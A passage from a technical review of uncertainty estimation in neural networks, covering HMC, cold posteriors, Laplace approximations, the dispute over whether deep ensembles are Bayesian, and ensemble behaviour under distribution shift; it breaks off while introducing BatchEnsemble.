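All four of these methods replace the posterior with something simpler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior itself, and the samples become exact if it runs for long enough. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the loss $U(w)$:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Follow its slide across the surface in many small steps, calculating the gradient on the whole training set at each one.
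3. Accept the end point as the next sample with a probability that corrects for the errors of the small steps. Otherwise, keep the old weights.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, using 512 TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a full pass through the training set. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 in each, for a total of about 61 million passes. Ordinary training of a similar network takes about 200. They wanted to know how a Bayesian neural network behaves when the approximation is no longer the main source of error, and they stress that they are not proposing HMC as a practical method.

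They checked their samples by comparing the variation within each chain with the variation between chains, which should match if every chain has explored the whole posterior. The match was close for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. It was poor for some of the weights, so the chains had not explored every part of the posterior equally. For predictions, the samples are still much stronger evidence about the true posterior than methods that use less computation can provide.

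Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a related method that needs less compute, adds noise to ordinary training steps on small batches. It leaves out the acceptance step, so its samples are biased.

### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that a more accurate posterior gave worse results, whereas it should give better ones if the Bayesian average is the right prediction. Jasper Snoek, one of the NeurIPS presenters, co-authored the paper.

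They added a temperature $T$ to the posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \exp\big(-U(w)/T\big)$$

This temperature reshapes the distribution over weights, not the network's outputs as in temperature scaling. At $T = 1$ it gives the posterior from Bayes' rule. A lower temperature gives a "cold posterior", which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at $T = 1$, it is 1,024 times as probable at $T = 0.1$. Bayes' rule does not justify cooling to 0.1, which is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

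Wenzel and colleagues tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text model on IMDB film reviews. At a temperature of $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved greatly below $T = 0.1$, and the average still beat the single network at $T = 0.0001$. Calibration and the Brier score also improved. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

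The effect had appeared in earlier work without attracting much attention. Wenzel and colleagues list several papers that lowered the temperature or reduced the weight of the KL term in the ELBO, one of them to as little as 0.00001. The cooling in one of these papers came from a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T = 1$.

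They then looked for the cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccurate sampler | Comparison with HMC on artificial data for which $T = 1$ is best by design | Both samplers did best at $T = 1$ |
| Noise from small batches | Batches of 32 to 256 pictures | A temperature below 1 was still best |
| Too few sampled networks | A calculation of how much a larger sample would help | Sample size couldn't explain the effect |
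| Training tricks that distort the likelihood | A ResNet without those tricks | The effect remained, though the result was "slightly inconclusive" |
| The wrong prior variance | A range of variances | The effect appeared at every one |
| An unsuitable kind of prior | Networks with random weights from the prior | Each network favoured the same few classes for all pictures |

The last result suggests a problem with the prior. A Gaussian prior on the weights implies that nearly every picture belongs to the same few classes, which is an odd assumption for a prior that looks neutral. The effect also grew with network size. Wenzel and colleagues consider the prior a likely contributor but do not settle on a cause.

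Snoek also co-wrote one of the replies, *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020), which argues that common priors assume far too much noise in the labels. The labels in CIFAR-10 are very reliable, so asking someone to label a picture again would add little information. A prior that assumes noisy labels makes each one count as weak evidence, and a cold posterior partly corrects this by counting each label several times. Cooling may therefore come closer to what researchers believe, even though it breaks Bayes' rule. The paper shows that cooling is equivalent to changing the prior for Gaussian process regression, but no such direct equivalence exists for classification. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) takes up the classification case.

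Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the pictures, but the likelihood counted each picture only once. The network therefore saw more data than the formula assumed, so a sharper posterior was reasonable. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code without augmentation, they saw no cold posterior effect. They also read one of the earlier paper's plots as showing nearly the best performance at $T = 1$ once augmentation and another distorting component were removed. Wenzel and colleagues had called that experiment inconclusive.

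This explanation is convincing for CIFAR-10, but flipped pictures can't explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues describe the likelihood as already clean. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same kind of text model and got the best accuracy and likelihood at $T = 1$. However, they used a prior variance of 1/40 rather than Wenzel and colleagues' 1, and a sampler that needs far more computation. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

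Whatever the cause, the dispute concerns test data from the training distribution. Neither reply shows that an uncooled posterior is reliable under shift.

### The accurate posterior on corrupted pictures

Izmailov and colleagues found that, as expected from Bayesian theory, HMC had better accuracy and likelihood than every other method on ordinary test data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. On the image data, the other methods included an ensemble of 50 networks. Calibration was similar for most methods and worst for the single network.

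They next tested whether confidence could separate CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of new classes. The score in this table is the AUROC, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 picture gets a higher confidence than a random picture from a new class. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the new classes | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
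| SVHN house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble in both tests. ODIN and Mahalanobis, two methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, did much better on the house numbers. Averaging over the posterior therefore helped a little, but did not make unfamiliar pictures easy to recognise.

Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC on corrupted images of the known classes, using the same 16 corruptions of CIFAR-10 as the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. Surprisingly, ensembles and SGLD were consistently more robust than HMC. Under strong corruption, even a single ordinary network did better than HMC, which was the worst of all the methods they tested.

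The finding is especially credible because Wilson, a leading advocate of Bayesian deep learning, co-wrote the paper. The corruption test was limited to one network design and one small image collection, without data augmentation. Still, the finding removes the usual explanation for a Bayesian method's failure, that the approximation was too crude. It also makes the earlier successes harder to interpret, because if SGLD is more robust than HMC, its robustness can't come from matching the posterior more closely.

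### Why unused weights do harm

A companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), traces the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. For example, a corner pixel may be black, with a value of zero, in every training image of a handwritten digit. Its weight always multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on that weight and, by Bayes' rule, the weight's posterior equals its prior. In Gal's formula for the linear model, the feature adds nothing to $\Phi^\top\Phi$, so its weight keeps the full prior variance $s^2$.

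This does no harm while the pixel stays black. Now suppose that camera noise raises 100 such pixels from 0 to 0.5, and that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. In each network sampled from the posterior, these pixels together add a different random amount to the input of a hidden unit. The standard deviation of that amount across networks is $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$.

Averaging does not remove the disturbance, because a ReLU unit cuts off only the negative inputs:

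| Input from the other pixels | Output without noise | Average output with noise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.53 |

A unit that should be off is now on in many of the sampled networks, so the later layers receive signals for features that aren't in the picture. The averaged prediction can therefore be wrong as well as uncertain.

Ordinary training avoids this largely as a side effect of penalizing large weights. The data don't affect the weight, so the penalty pushes it to zero, and noise multiplied by zero has no effect. Ensembles of ordinary networks avoid the problem for the same reason. Dropout does too, because it multiplies the trained weight by zero or one, so a weight close to zero varies very little.

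Colour photographs rarely contain pixels that are always black, but they have a similar weakness. Neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ usually have almost the same value. Their joint contribution is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2).$$

If $x_1 - x_2$ is close to zero throughout training, the data determine $w_1 + w_2$ but barely constrain $w_1 - w_2$, which keeps most of its prior spread. Random noise makes the two pixels differ, so predictions start to depend on $w_1 - w_2$. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so this mechanism should make noise more damaging than blur. This fits the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that HMC samples were much less robust than ordinary networks to many types of noise.

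It also explains why they found that a cold posterior made HMC more robust. Cooling narrows the prior as well as the likelihood, and multiplies the prior's variance by $T$. At $T = 0.01$, the noise in the example would have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 5, and the unit that should be off would output only 0.004 on average.

A more direct remedy is to change the prior. The weights on an always-black pixel need a prior with very little spread, and so does any combination of weights that responds to a pattern missing from the training pictures. One way to do this is to match the prior covariance of the first layer's weights to the covariance $\Sigma_x$ of the training inputs:

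$$p(w_{\text{first}}) = N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the standard deviation of the noise in the example falls from 5 to 0.05, while the weights on informative pixels can still vary.

This change can work well against noise in patterns that were missing from training, but it doesn't protect against a corruption that changes pixels the network relies on, such as a strong shift in brightness. The Bayesian average was originally attractive because uncertainty would grow on inputs unlike the training data, but under the new prior, the network ignores unfamiliar patterns instead of becoming less certain about them. This is right for camera noise, but it would be wrong for a new symptom in a part of the scan that was always dark in the training data.

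The training data can't determine which of these applies, because they contain no information about that weight. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that wherever changing the weights leaves the likelihood unchanged, the prior alone determines how the posterior spreads its probability.

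### "Spoiler: this will fail!"

Hauberg planned to use his August 2026 lectures at the Danish PhD school to review Bayesian inference, apply it to neural networks and then explain why it failed. He wrote "spoiler: this will fail!" in the plan and told students he wanted to make them sceptical rather than sell them a solution.

His main example is the Laplace approximation, which works tolerably on small networks and badly on larger ones. He considers two explanations. Training may stop before the exact minimum of the loss, but correcting for this makes no useful difference. The Hessian may also contain negative curvature, which can't be turned into a variance. This does cause trouble, but the sampled networks are still poor after the standard fix, which is to use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), an approximation of the Hessian without negative curvature. Restricting the method to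 the last layer is "hit-or-miss". He adds that other Bayesian approximations show the same pattern, so the crudeness of the Laplace approximation can't be the whole problem.

Later in the DTU slides, Hauberg argues that the problem arises because many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same function. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ and the data follow $y = x$. The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly, and so do (2, ½), (4, ¼) and every other pair whose product is 1.

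Apply Laplace at (1, 1). The loss is steep when both weights grow together and flat when one grows as the other shrinks by the same amount. Suppose the resulting Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one:

| Weights | Function | Density, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $f(x) = x$ | 1 |
| (2, ½) | $f(x) = x$ | 0.001 |
| (2, 0) | $f(x) = 0$ | 0.37 |

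The Gaussian assigns two very different densities to the same function. It also assigns over 300 times as much density to a network that always outputs zero as to one that fits perfectly. The perfect solutions lie along a curve, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line that moves away from it.

Larger networks have more of these redundant directions. With 10,000 training pictures and ten classes, the GGN has at most 100,000 independent directions that change the training predictions. In a network with a million weights, small changes along at least 900,000 independent directions therefore have no effect on those predictions.

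A variant called linearised Laplace samples weights from the same Gaussian but predicts with a linear approximation of the network around $w^*$. The diagnosis also explains why this cruder network predicts better. In the example, the linearised network is $f(x) = x + (w_1 - 1)x + (w_2 - 1)x$. At (2, 0) the two weight changes cancel and it correctly outputs $x$, while the real network outputs zero. Linearisation removes the harm from redundant directions only approximately, because real networks are not linear in their weights.

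Hauberg and his colleagues use the same idea to build a new approximation. They draw random weights from a Gaussian and keep only the part that lies along directions that don't change the predictions on the training data. The sampled networks therefore make almost the same predictions on every training picture but can disagree on other inputs.

Finding these directions for the full GGN would take far too much computation. However, a direction that leaves predictions unchanged on the whole training set must also leave them unchanged on every small batch. The algorithm therefore takes a direction and removes the part that would change predictions on one batch, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until the direction hardly changes. John von Neumann devised this procedure, called alternating projections.

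The method runs on an image model with 28 million weights trained on ImageNet. Hauberg reports that performance on ordinary test data did not change and that the method seemed to detect unfamiliar inputs best among those compared. In a model that reconstructs pictures of skin conditions, the correlation between uncertainty and reconstruction error was 0.92. These results come from his own group.

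They also address a different problem from the one found with HMC. Detecting a photograph from another collection requires the sampled networks to disagree, whereas classifying a noisy picture of a cat requires most of them to be right. The weight on a pixel that is always black in the training data doesn't affect the training predictions, so this method lets it vary freely. By the companion paper's reasoning, the method should detect camera noise easily but may still misclassify the picture.

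Hauberg tells the students, "We currently do not recommend our own stuff", and warns them to "be skeptical of sales people in this field". He says a more faithful method, which moves along the curved sets of equivalent weights, builds better models but takes too much computation to be worthwhile. He closes by saying that Bayesian methods "give you what you want, but they don't work", while single networks work but don't provide model uncertainty.

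## Deep ensembles and the dispute over whether they are Bayesian

An obvious way to get model uncertainty from ordinary networks is to use a deep ensemble, which means training several networks and seeing where they disagree. Tran and colleagues list deep ensembles among their simple baselines and say they are consistently among the best methods, especially under shift.

### The algorithm

Machine learning competitors had long used ensembles to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to estimate uncertainty. The procedure has four steps:

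1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as negative log-likelihood (NLL).
2. Give $M$ networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. For a new input, average the $M$ predictive distributions with equal weight:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

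The networks never interact, so engineers can train them at the same time on different machines. The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds examples slightly altered so that the network is more likely to get them wrong. This step helped on some data, but on images of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

Older ensemble methods usually train each model on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so each model sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety without it.

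Suppose three networks classify the same photograph and give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. The ensemble's probability is their average, (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.30)/3 = 0.73. This is lower than the first two networks' probabilities because the third network predicts "dog".

When the networks predict a quantity, each outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks predict weights of 4, 5 and 6 kg, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 5 kg with a variance of 1 + 0.67 = 1.67. The 1 is data uncertainty, and the 0.67 comes from disagreement between the networks.

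### What averaging guarantees

The NLL of a single prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This function is convex, which means that it curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality applies:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(-\log p_m\big)$$

The loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the networks. For the photograph above, with two classes:

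| Correct label | Loss of each network | Average of the three losses | Loss of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.01, 0.11, 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 4.61, 2.30, 0.36 | 2.42 | 1.31 |

In both rows, the ensemble's loss is lower than the networks' average loss but never lower than the best network's. The gain over the average is largest when the confident networks are wrong. The inequality holds for every input whose correct label is one of the known classes, even if the input is blurred or noisy, but it doesn't limit how high the ensemble's loss can be.

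The same argument works for the Brier score. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the gain in this score equals the variance of the networks' predictions. In the example, the gain is 0.094 whichever label is correct, if the score averages the squared errors over the classes rather than summing them.

Neither result guarantees calibration. Averaging can lower confidence but can't raise it above the networks' average confidence. This helps calibration when the networks are overconfident but can worsen it when they are not.

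For example, suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by the furniture. Each always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the pictures and are right on 94% of those, but the ensemble's confidence there is still 0.8. On the other pictures, their predictions average to 0.5. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.10, compared with 0 for each network, even though its NLL is better, at 0.43 instead of 0.50.

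### The original results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with up to ten networks. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, while the NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, as Ovadia and colleagues also found in their 2019 benchmark.

Ensembles of five networks matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout on NLL in nearly all of ten small regression problems, though their point predictions were sometimes worse. On a dataset on building energy use, the ensemble's typical error was higher than dropout's (2.09 against 1.66), but its NLL was lower (1.38 against 1.99). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training on NLL instead of squared error.

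They also showed letters, which were new classes, to networks trained on handwritten digits. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions became more spread out, while dropout still classified some letters with very high confidence. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 for the digit experiments, after 0.5 had done worse. Gal recommends tuning the rate, so a more careful search might have narrowed the gap between dropout and the ensemble.

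### Why different starts lead to different solutions

Theory does not explain why random starts alone should be enough. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) looked for the reason in the loss landscape, the surface formed by the training loss over all possible weights. They hypothesized that separate training runs end in different low regions of this surface, while most Bayesian approximations explore only one.

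Since different weights can compute the same function, Fort and colleagues also measured how often two networks gave different labels to the same pictures. Saved copies from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed far more, although their accuracy was similar.

They then compared random starts with four ways of sampling networks around one trained solution, including dropout and two kinds of Gaussian. They drew five networks with each method and showed them SVHN house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes the networks had learned. The table gives the divergence between the five predictions, which is zero when all five are the same:

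| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian that includes the main correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

Methods that explore around one solution could make the networks disagree more by moving further from it, but the networks then became less accurate. Training from random starts gave the best combination of accuracy and disagreement, and its advantage was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

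Disagreement matters under shift because averaging five nearly identical overconfident predictions produces another overconfident prediction. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap in disagreement between random starts and the other methods widened. Fort and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the ensembles' lead in the 2019 benchmark, which Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote. Their evidence about variational methods is indirect, however, because they did not train a variational network. They instead fitted Gaussians to weights from an ordinary training run as a stand-in for variational inference.

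Fort and colleagues found a barrier of high loss on the straight line between two solutions, but they also found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. The predictions still change along these paths, so the solutions are different functions even though low-loss paths connect them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the solutions as separated by barriers of high loss, a common picture that holds for the straight line but not for the curved paths.

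### Two tutorials, two accounts

In his July 2020 ICML tutorial, Wilson taught deep ensembles as a practical method of Bayesian deep learning. Five months later, Tran and colleagues told the NeurIPS audience that Bayes and ensembles are "critically different mindsets". They acknowledged that many researchers treat one as a special case of the other, but said this works only "under trivial settings".

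Tran and colleagues distinguish ensembles from Bayesian methods in two ways. A Bayesian prior gives different probabilities to infinitely many functions, whereas an ensemble has finitely many and weights them equally from the start. An ensemble can also combine its members in any way that works, even one with no probabilistic meaning, while a Bayesian must average according to the posterior.

They cite Minka (2002), *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, for support. Minka describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection". It assumes that one model produced all the data and spreads probability across models only because nobody yet knows which one did. Combining models instead creates new hypotheses that no single model could express.

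The difference is clear with a fair coin and two models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. After 1,000 tosses with 505 heads, the first model's likelihood is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times the second's. The Bayesian average therefore predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.9, while a plain average of the two models gives the correct answer, 0.5. More tosses usually make the Bayesian answer more certain but no better, because neither model is correct.

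Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accept Minka's point but deny that it applies to deep ensembles. A deep ensemble trains one flexible architecture several times. In the coin example, each network would learn the probability 0.5 from the data, so the ensemble would not be a mixture of two fixed, wrong models. With enough data, its members should converge on the same answer, as a Bayesian posterior does.

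Their positive argument is that the integral defining the Bayesian prediction can be calculated well without faithful samples from the posterior. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function contribute almost the same term, so the second adds little. A few settings from different low-loss regions can therefore approximate the integral better than many from one region. On this view, ordinary training is the crudest approximation because it uses a single point, and a deep ensemble improves on it by adding more points.

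They tested this on a small one-dimensional problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as a close approximation to the exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came much closer to the HMC result than variational inference did, which was extremely overconfident in the gaps between groups of data. Adding networks improved the ensemble's approximation, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution hardly changed the error of variational inference.

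### The prior in each account

The two sides disagree about how much the prior matters. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, writes that the distinguishing feature of a Bayesian approach is averaging over weights, "not the prior, or Bayes rule". He and Izmailov add that a prior over weights means little without the network's architecture, which determines the functions those weights produce. For example, a Gaussian prior on the weights of an image network makes two pictures of the same digit more likely to get similar outputs than pictures of different digits, even before training.

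Tran and colleagues treat the prior as a defining part of the Bayesian approach and a source of its difficulties. They call the standard normal prior "not great" and warn that Bayesian methods make sense when the model is well specified, which is hard to achieve with deep networks. They like ensembles partly because they avoid choosing a prior and approximating the resulting posterior.

A deep ensemble is not entirely free of priors, since the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The harder problem for Wilson's account is that the ensemble weights its networks equally. Suppose the posterior gives 90% of its probability to networks that rely on ears, which give the cat in the field a probability of 0.95, and 10% to networks that rely on furniture, which give it 0.15. The Bayesian average is 0.87, but an ensemble with one network of each kind gives 0.55. How often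 training finds each solution depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, and those frequencies need not match the posterior.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) supports Wilson's side of the argument by a different route. Empirical Bayes means choosing the prior to suit the data, usually by maximizing the marginal likelihood, $\int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$, which is the likelihood of the training data $D$ averaged over the prior. If any prior is allowed, this average is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights. Suppose five settings of the weights fit equally well and the prior gives each a probability of one fifth. Their likelihoods are the same, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the Bayesian average is the five-network ensemble.

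The algebra is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the definition of a prior. Tran and colleagues use the term for what someone believed before training, and a prior chosen after training does not express that. The calculation also works for any other weighting of the five settings, so it cannot explain why equal weights should predict well on new data.

### What MultiSWAG was meant to show

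Wilson and Izmailov also reasoned that if a deep ensemble approximates an integral with one point in each low-loss region, covering each region more fully should improve the approximation. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains several networks from different starting points, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and averages the predictions of 20 networks sampled from each Gaussian. It takes as long to train as a deep ensemble, but each prediction takes about 20 times as much computation.

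They repeated the CIFAR-10 corruption test from the 2019 benchmark. On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. On lightly corrupted images, it was better mainly when the ensembles were small. MultiSWA, a version that keeps only the centre of each Gaussian, also beat the deep ensemble. It takes less compute to run than MultiSWAG and no more than a deep ensemble.

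These results are stronger evidence that combining the two methods helps than that the Bayesian explanation is correct. Fort and colleagues had already found that sampling around each solution adds to the benefit of random starts, and they described this in terms of diversity and accuracy. MultiSWA's success also suggests that part of the gain comes from finding a better centre for each region, without averaging over the region at prediction time.

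### How close ensembles come to the Bayesian average

Experiments on real images give less support than Wilson and Izmailov's small example to the idea that an ensemble's predictions resemble the exact Bayesian ones. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods with the HMC predictions that Izmailov's group had published for CIFAR-10. Under corruption, dropout and SWAG, which each explore one region, came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did. Ensembles of such approximations, including MultiSWAG, came closest. Seligmann and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the HMC samples because separate chains don't agree well enough.

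HMC did so badly on corrupted images that resembling it is not an advantage there. A deep ensemble's robustness to noise must come partly from the ways it differs from the Bayesian average.

Anchored ensembling, a variant in the 2026 survey, illustrates this trade-off. It pulls each network's weights towards that network's own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, which brings the ensemble closer to Bayesian inference. But a weight on a pixel that is always black in the training data would keep its random value, so camera noise should disturb an anchored ensemble in the same way as it does HMC. This is an inference from the earlier explanation of HMC's failure and would need its own test.

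Abe and colleagues report another difference between deep ensembles and exact Bayesian inference. In their demonstration of exact inference, the sampled models disagreed more on shifted data than on ordinary data, even after accounting for noise. Deep ensembles did not show this extra disagreement. Abe and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's networks are not true posterior samples, but they don't rule out calling the ensemble a biased approximation.

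The dispute continued after both tutorials. In October 2021, Wilson and Izmailov defended their position again in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* and complained of critics who kept the same narrative while changing their arguments. The 2026 survey presents the Bayesian reading as established, then says that ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

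### Whether one larger network would do

Abe and colleagues also challenged the reason for recommending ensembles, which is that disagreement between networks protects an ensemble under shift. If so, no single network could offer the same protection. They tested this with 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks and newly trained ensembles.

Their first experiment splits an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For any ensemble,

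$$U(\text{ensemble}) = \text{variance between networks} + \text{average } U \text{ of the networks}.$$

For the probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30, this gives 0.394 = 0.188 + 0.207, apart from rounding. On shifted data the variance rose, as Fort and colleagues had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted pictures on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same. The shifted set had more variance because it contained more pictures on which the individual networks were uncertain. The variance therefore gave little warning of shift beyond what the individual networks' uncertainty gave, which weakens the case for the common practice of reading it as model uncertainty.

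Next they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar performance. Both had a Brier score of 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.76 between their improvements. The correlation would have been about the same between two ensembles of equal quality.

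Finally, they plotted each model's performance on shifted data against its performance on ordinary data. Single networks and ensembles lay close to the same trend, so an ensemble's improvement under shift was about what its improvement on ordinary data would predict. This was true of accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. They could not run the same test with ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary data was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted data.

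Abe and colleagues claim only that a larger network can match an ensemble once it performs as well on ordinary data, and adding filters does not always achieve that. Their result therefore need not conflict with the 2019 benchmark, in which doubling a network's filters did not improve its accuracy or calibration under strong corruption. They acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve predictions.

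Their shifted pictures all belonged to known classes, so the experiments don't show whether disagreement helps to recognise a new class, such as the bird in the cat-and-dog example.

### Realistic shifts and fine-tuned language models

Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Most of their networks were already trained on other data, and the researchers fine-tuned them, which means that they continued the training on the new task. They compared single models with ensembles of the same kind, including ensembles of dropout, SWAG and variational networks:

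| Task | Shift in the test data | Network | Effect of ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 182 animal species | New camera locations | ResNet-50 | Better accuracy and calibration |
| Classify buildings and land use from satellite images | Different years | DenseNet-121 | Better accuracy and calibration |
| Identify 1,139 genetic treatments of cells | New laboratory batches | ResNet-50 | Better accuracy and calibration |
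| Detect toxic comments | Worst result among groups the comments mention | DistilBERT | Almost none |
| Predict the star rating of a review | New reviewers | DistilBERT | Almost none |

On a sixth task, estimating wealth from satellite images, ensembles were better calibrated, but the differences in accuracy were too noisy to be significant.

Seligmann and colleagues also used a signed version of ECE, which keeps the sign of accuracy minus confidence in each bin, so a negative result means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. As expected from the averaging argument, ensembles were almost always less overconfident on images than single models, but they tended to become underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated.

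The 2025 results of Roschewitz and colleagues also support the recommendation for image networks. MultiSWAG did less well in the tests by Seligmann and colleagues. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout networks performed only slightly better than plain ensembles, and MultiSWAG was more overconfident than a deep ensemble on the image classification tasks.

Ensembles failed most clearly on the text tasks, where an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a compact language model, was no more accurate than one copy. Two forms of variational inference were the most accurate methods on both tasks, although variational inference had done badly in several earlier comparisons. However, these two methods were no better calibrated than the ordinary model, and on the reviews they were much more overconfident.

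Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the copies start so close together that they all end in the same region of the loss landscape. This fits the findings of Fort and colleagues, but it can't be the full explanation, because ensembles of the image networks still helped even though those networks also started from shared pretrained weights and differed only in their last layers. The number of training steps was also similar, with 84,000 for the toxic comments and 97,000 for the animals. Both text tasks used the same model, which is far smaller than current language models, so the failure may not extend to other designs.

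The 2026 survey still calls deep ensembles the gold standard, though it cites the work of Abe and colleagues as its first caution. The main limitation it lists is that five networks need five times the computation, memory and storage of one. A developer who fine-tunes a language model can check whether an ensemble is worth these extra resources by first training just two copies and comparing their predicted probabilities on data from a new source. If the probabilities are nearly always the same, averaging them will change almost nothing, and three more copies made in the same way are unlikely to help.

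## Cheaper ways to get robustness and uncertainty from one network

A team whose single network already fills its hardware can't use a deep ensemble. The third part of the NeurIPS tutorial covers ways to get similar benefits with fewer resources. Tran and colleagues call its recurring chart the "uncertainty-robustness frontier" and claim that the best methods get more quality from a given number of parameters by averaging predictions and building in useful assumptions. The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, so it illustrates this claim but doesn't test it.

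BatchEnsemble and MIMO average predictions, while AugMix and SNGP build in assumptions. Each of the four papers has at least one presenter as a co-author. The papers date from 2019 and 2020 and use networks that are small by current standards.

### BatchEnsemble

Tran and colleagues suggest thinking of an ensemble as one giant network whose parts never connect. Its parts could then share most of their weights, as long as they still make different predictions. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, do this with one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and two small vectors for each member $i$:

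$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The vector $r_i$ has one number for each input of the layer and $s_i$ has one for each output. Their outer product $r_i s_i^\top$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W$, and the circle means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, for example:

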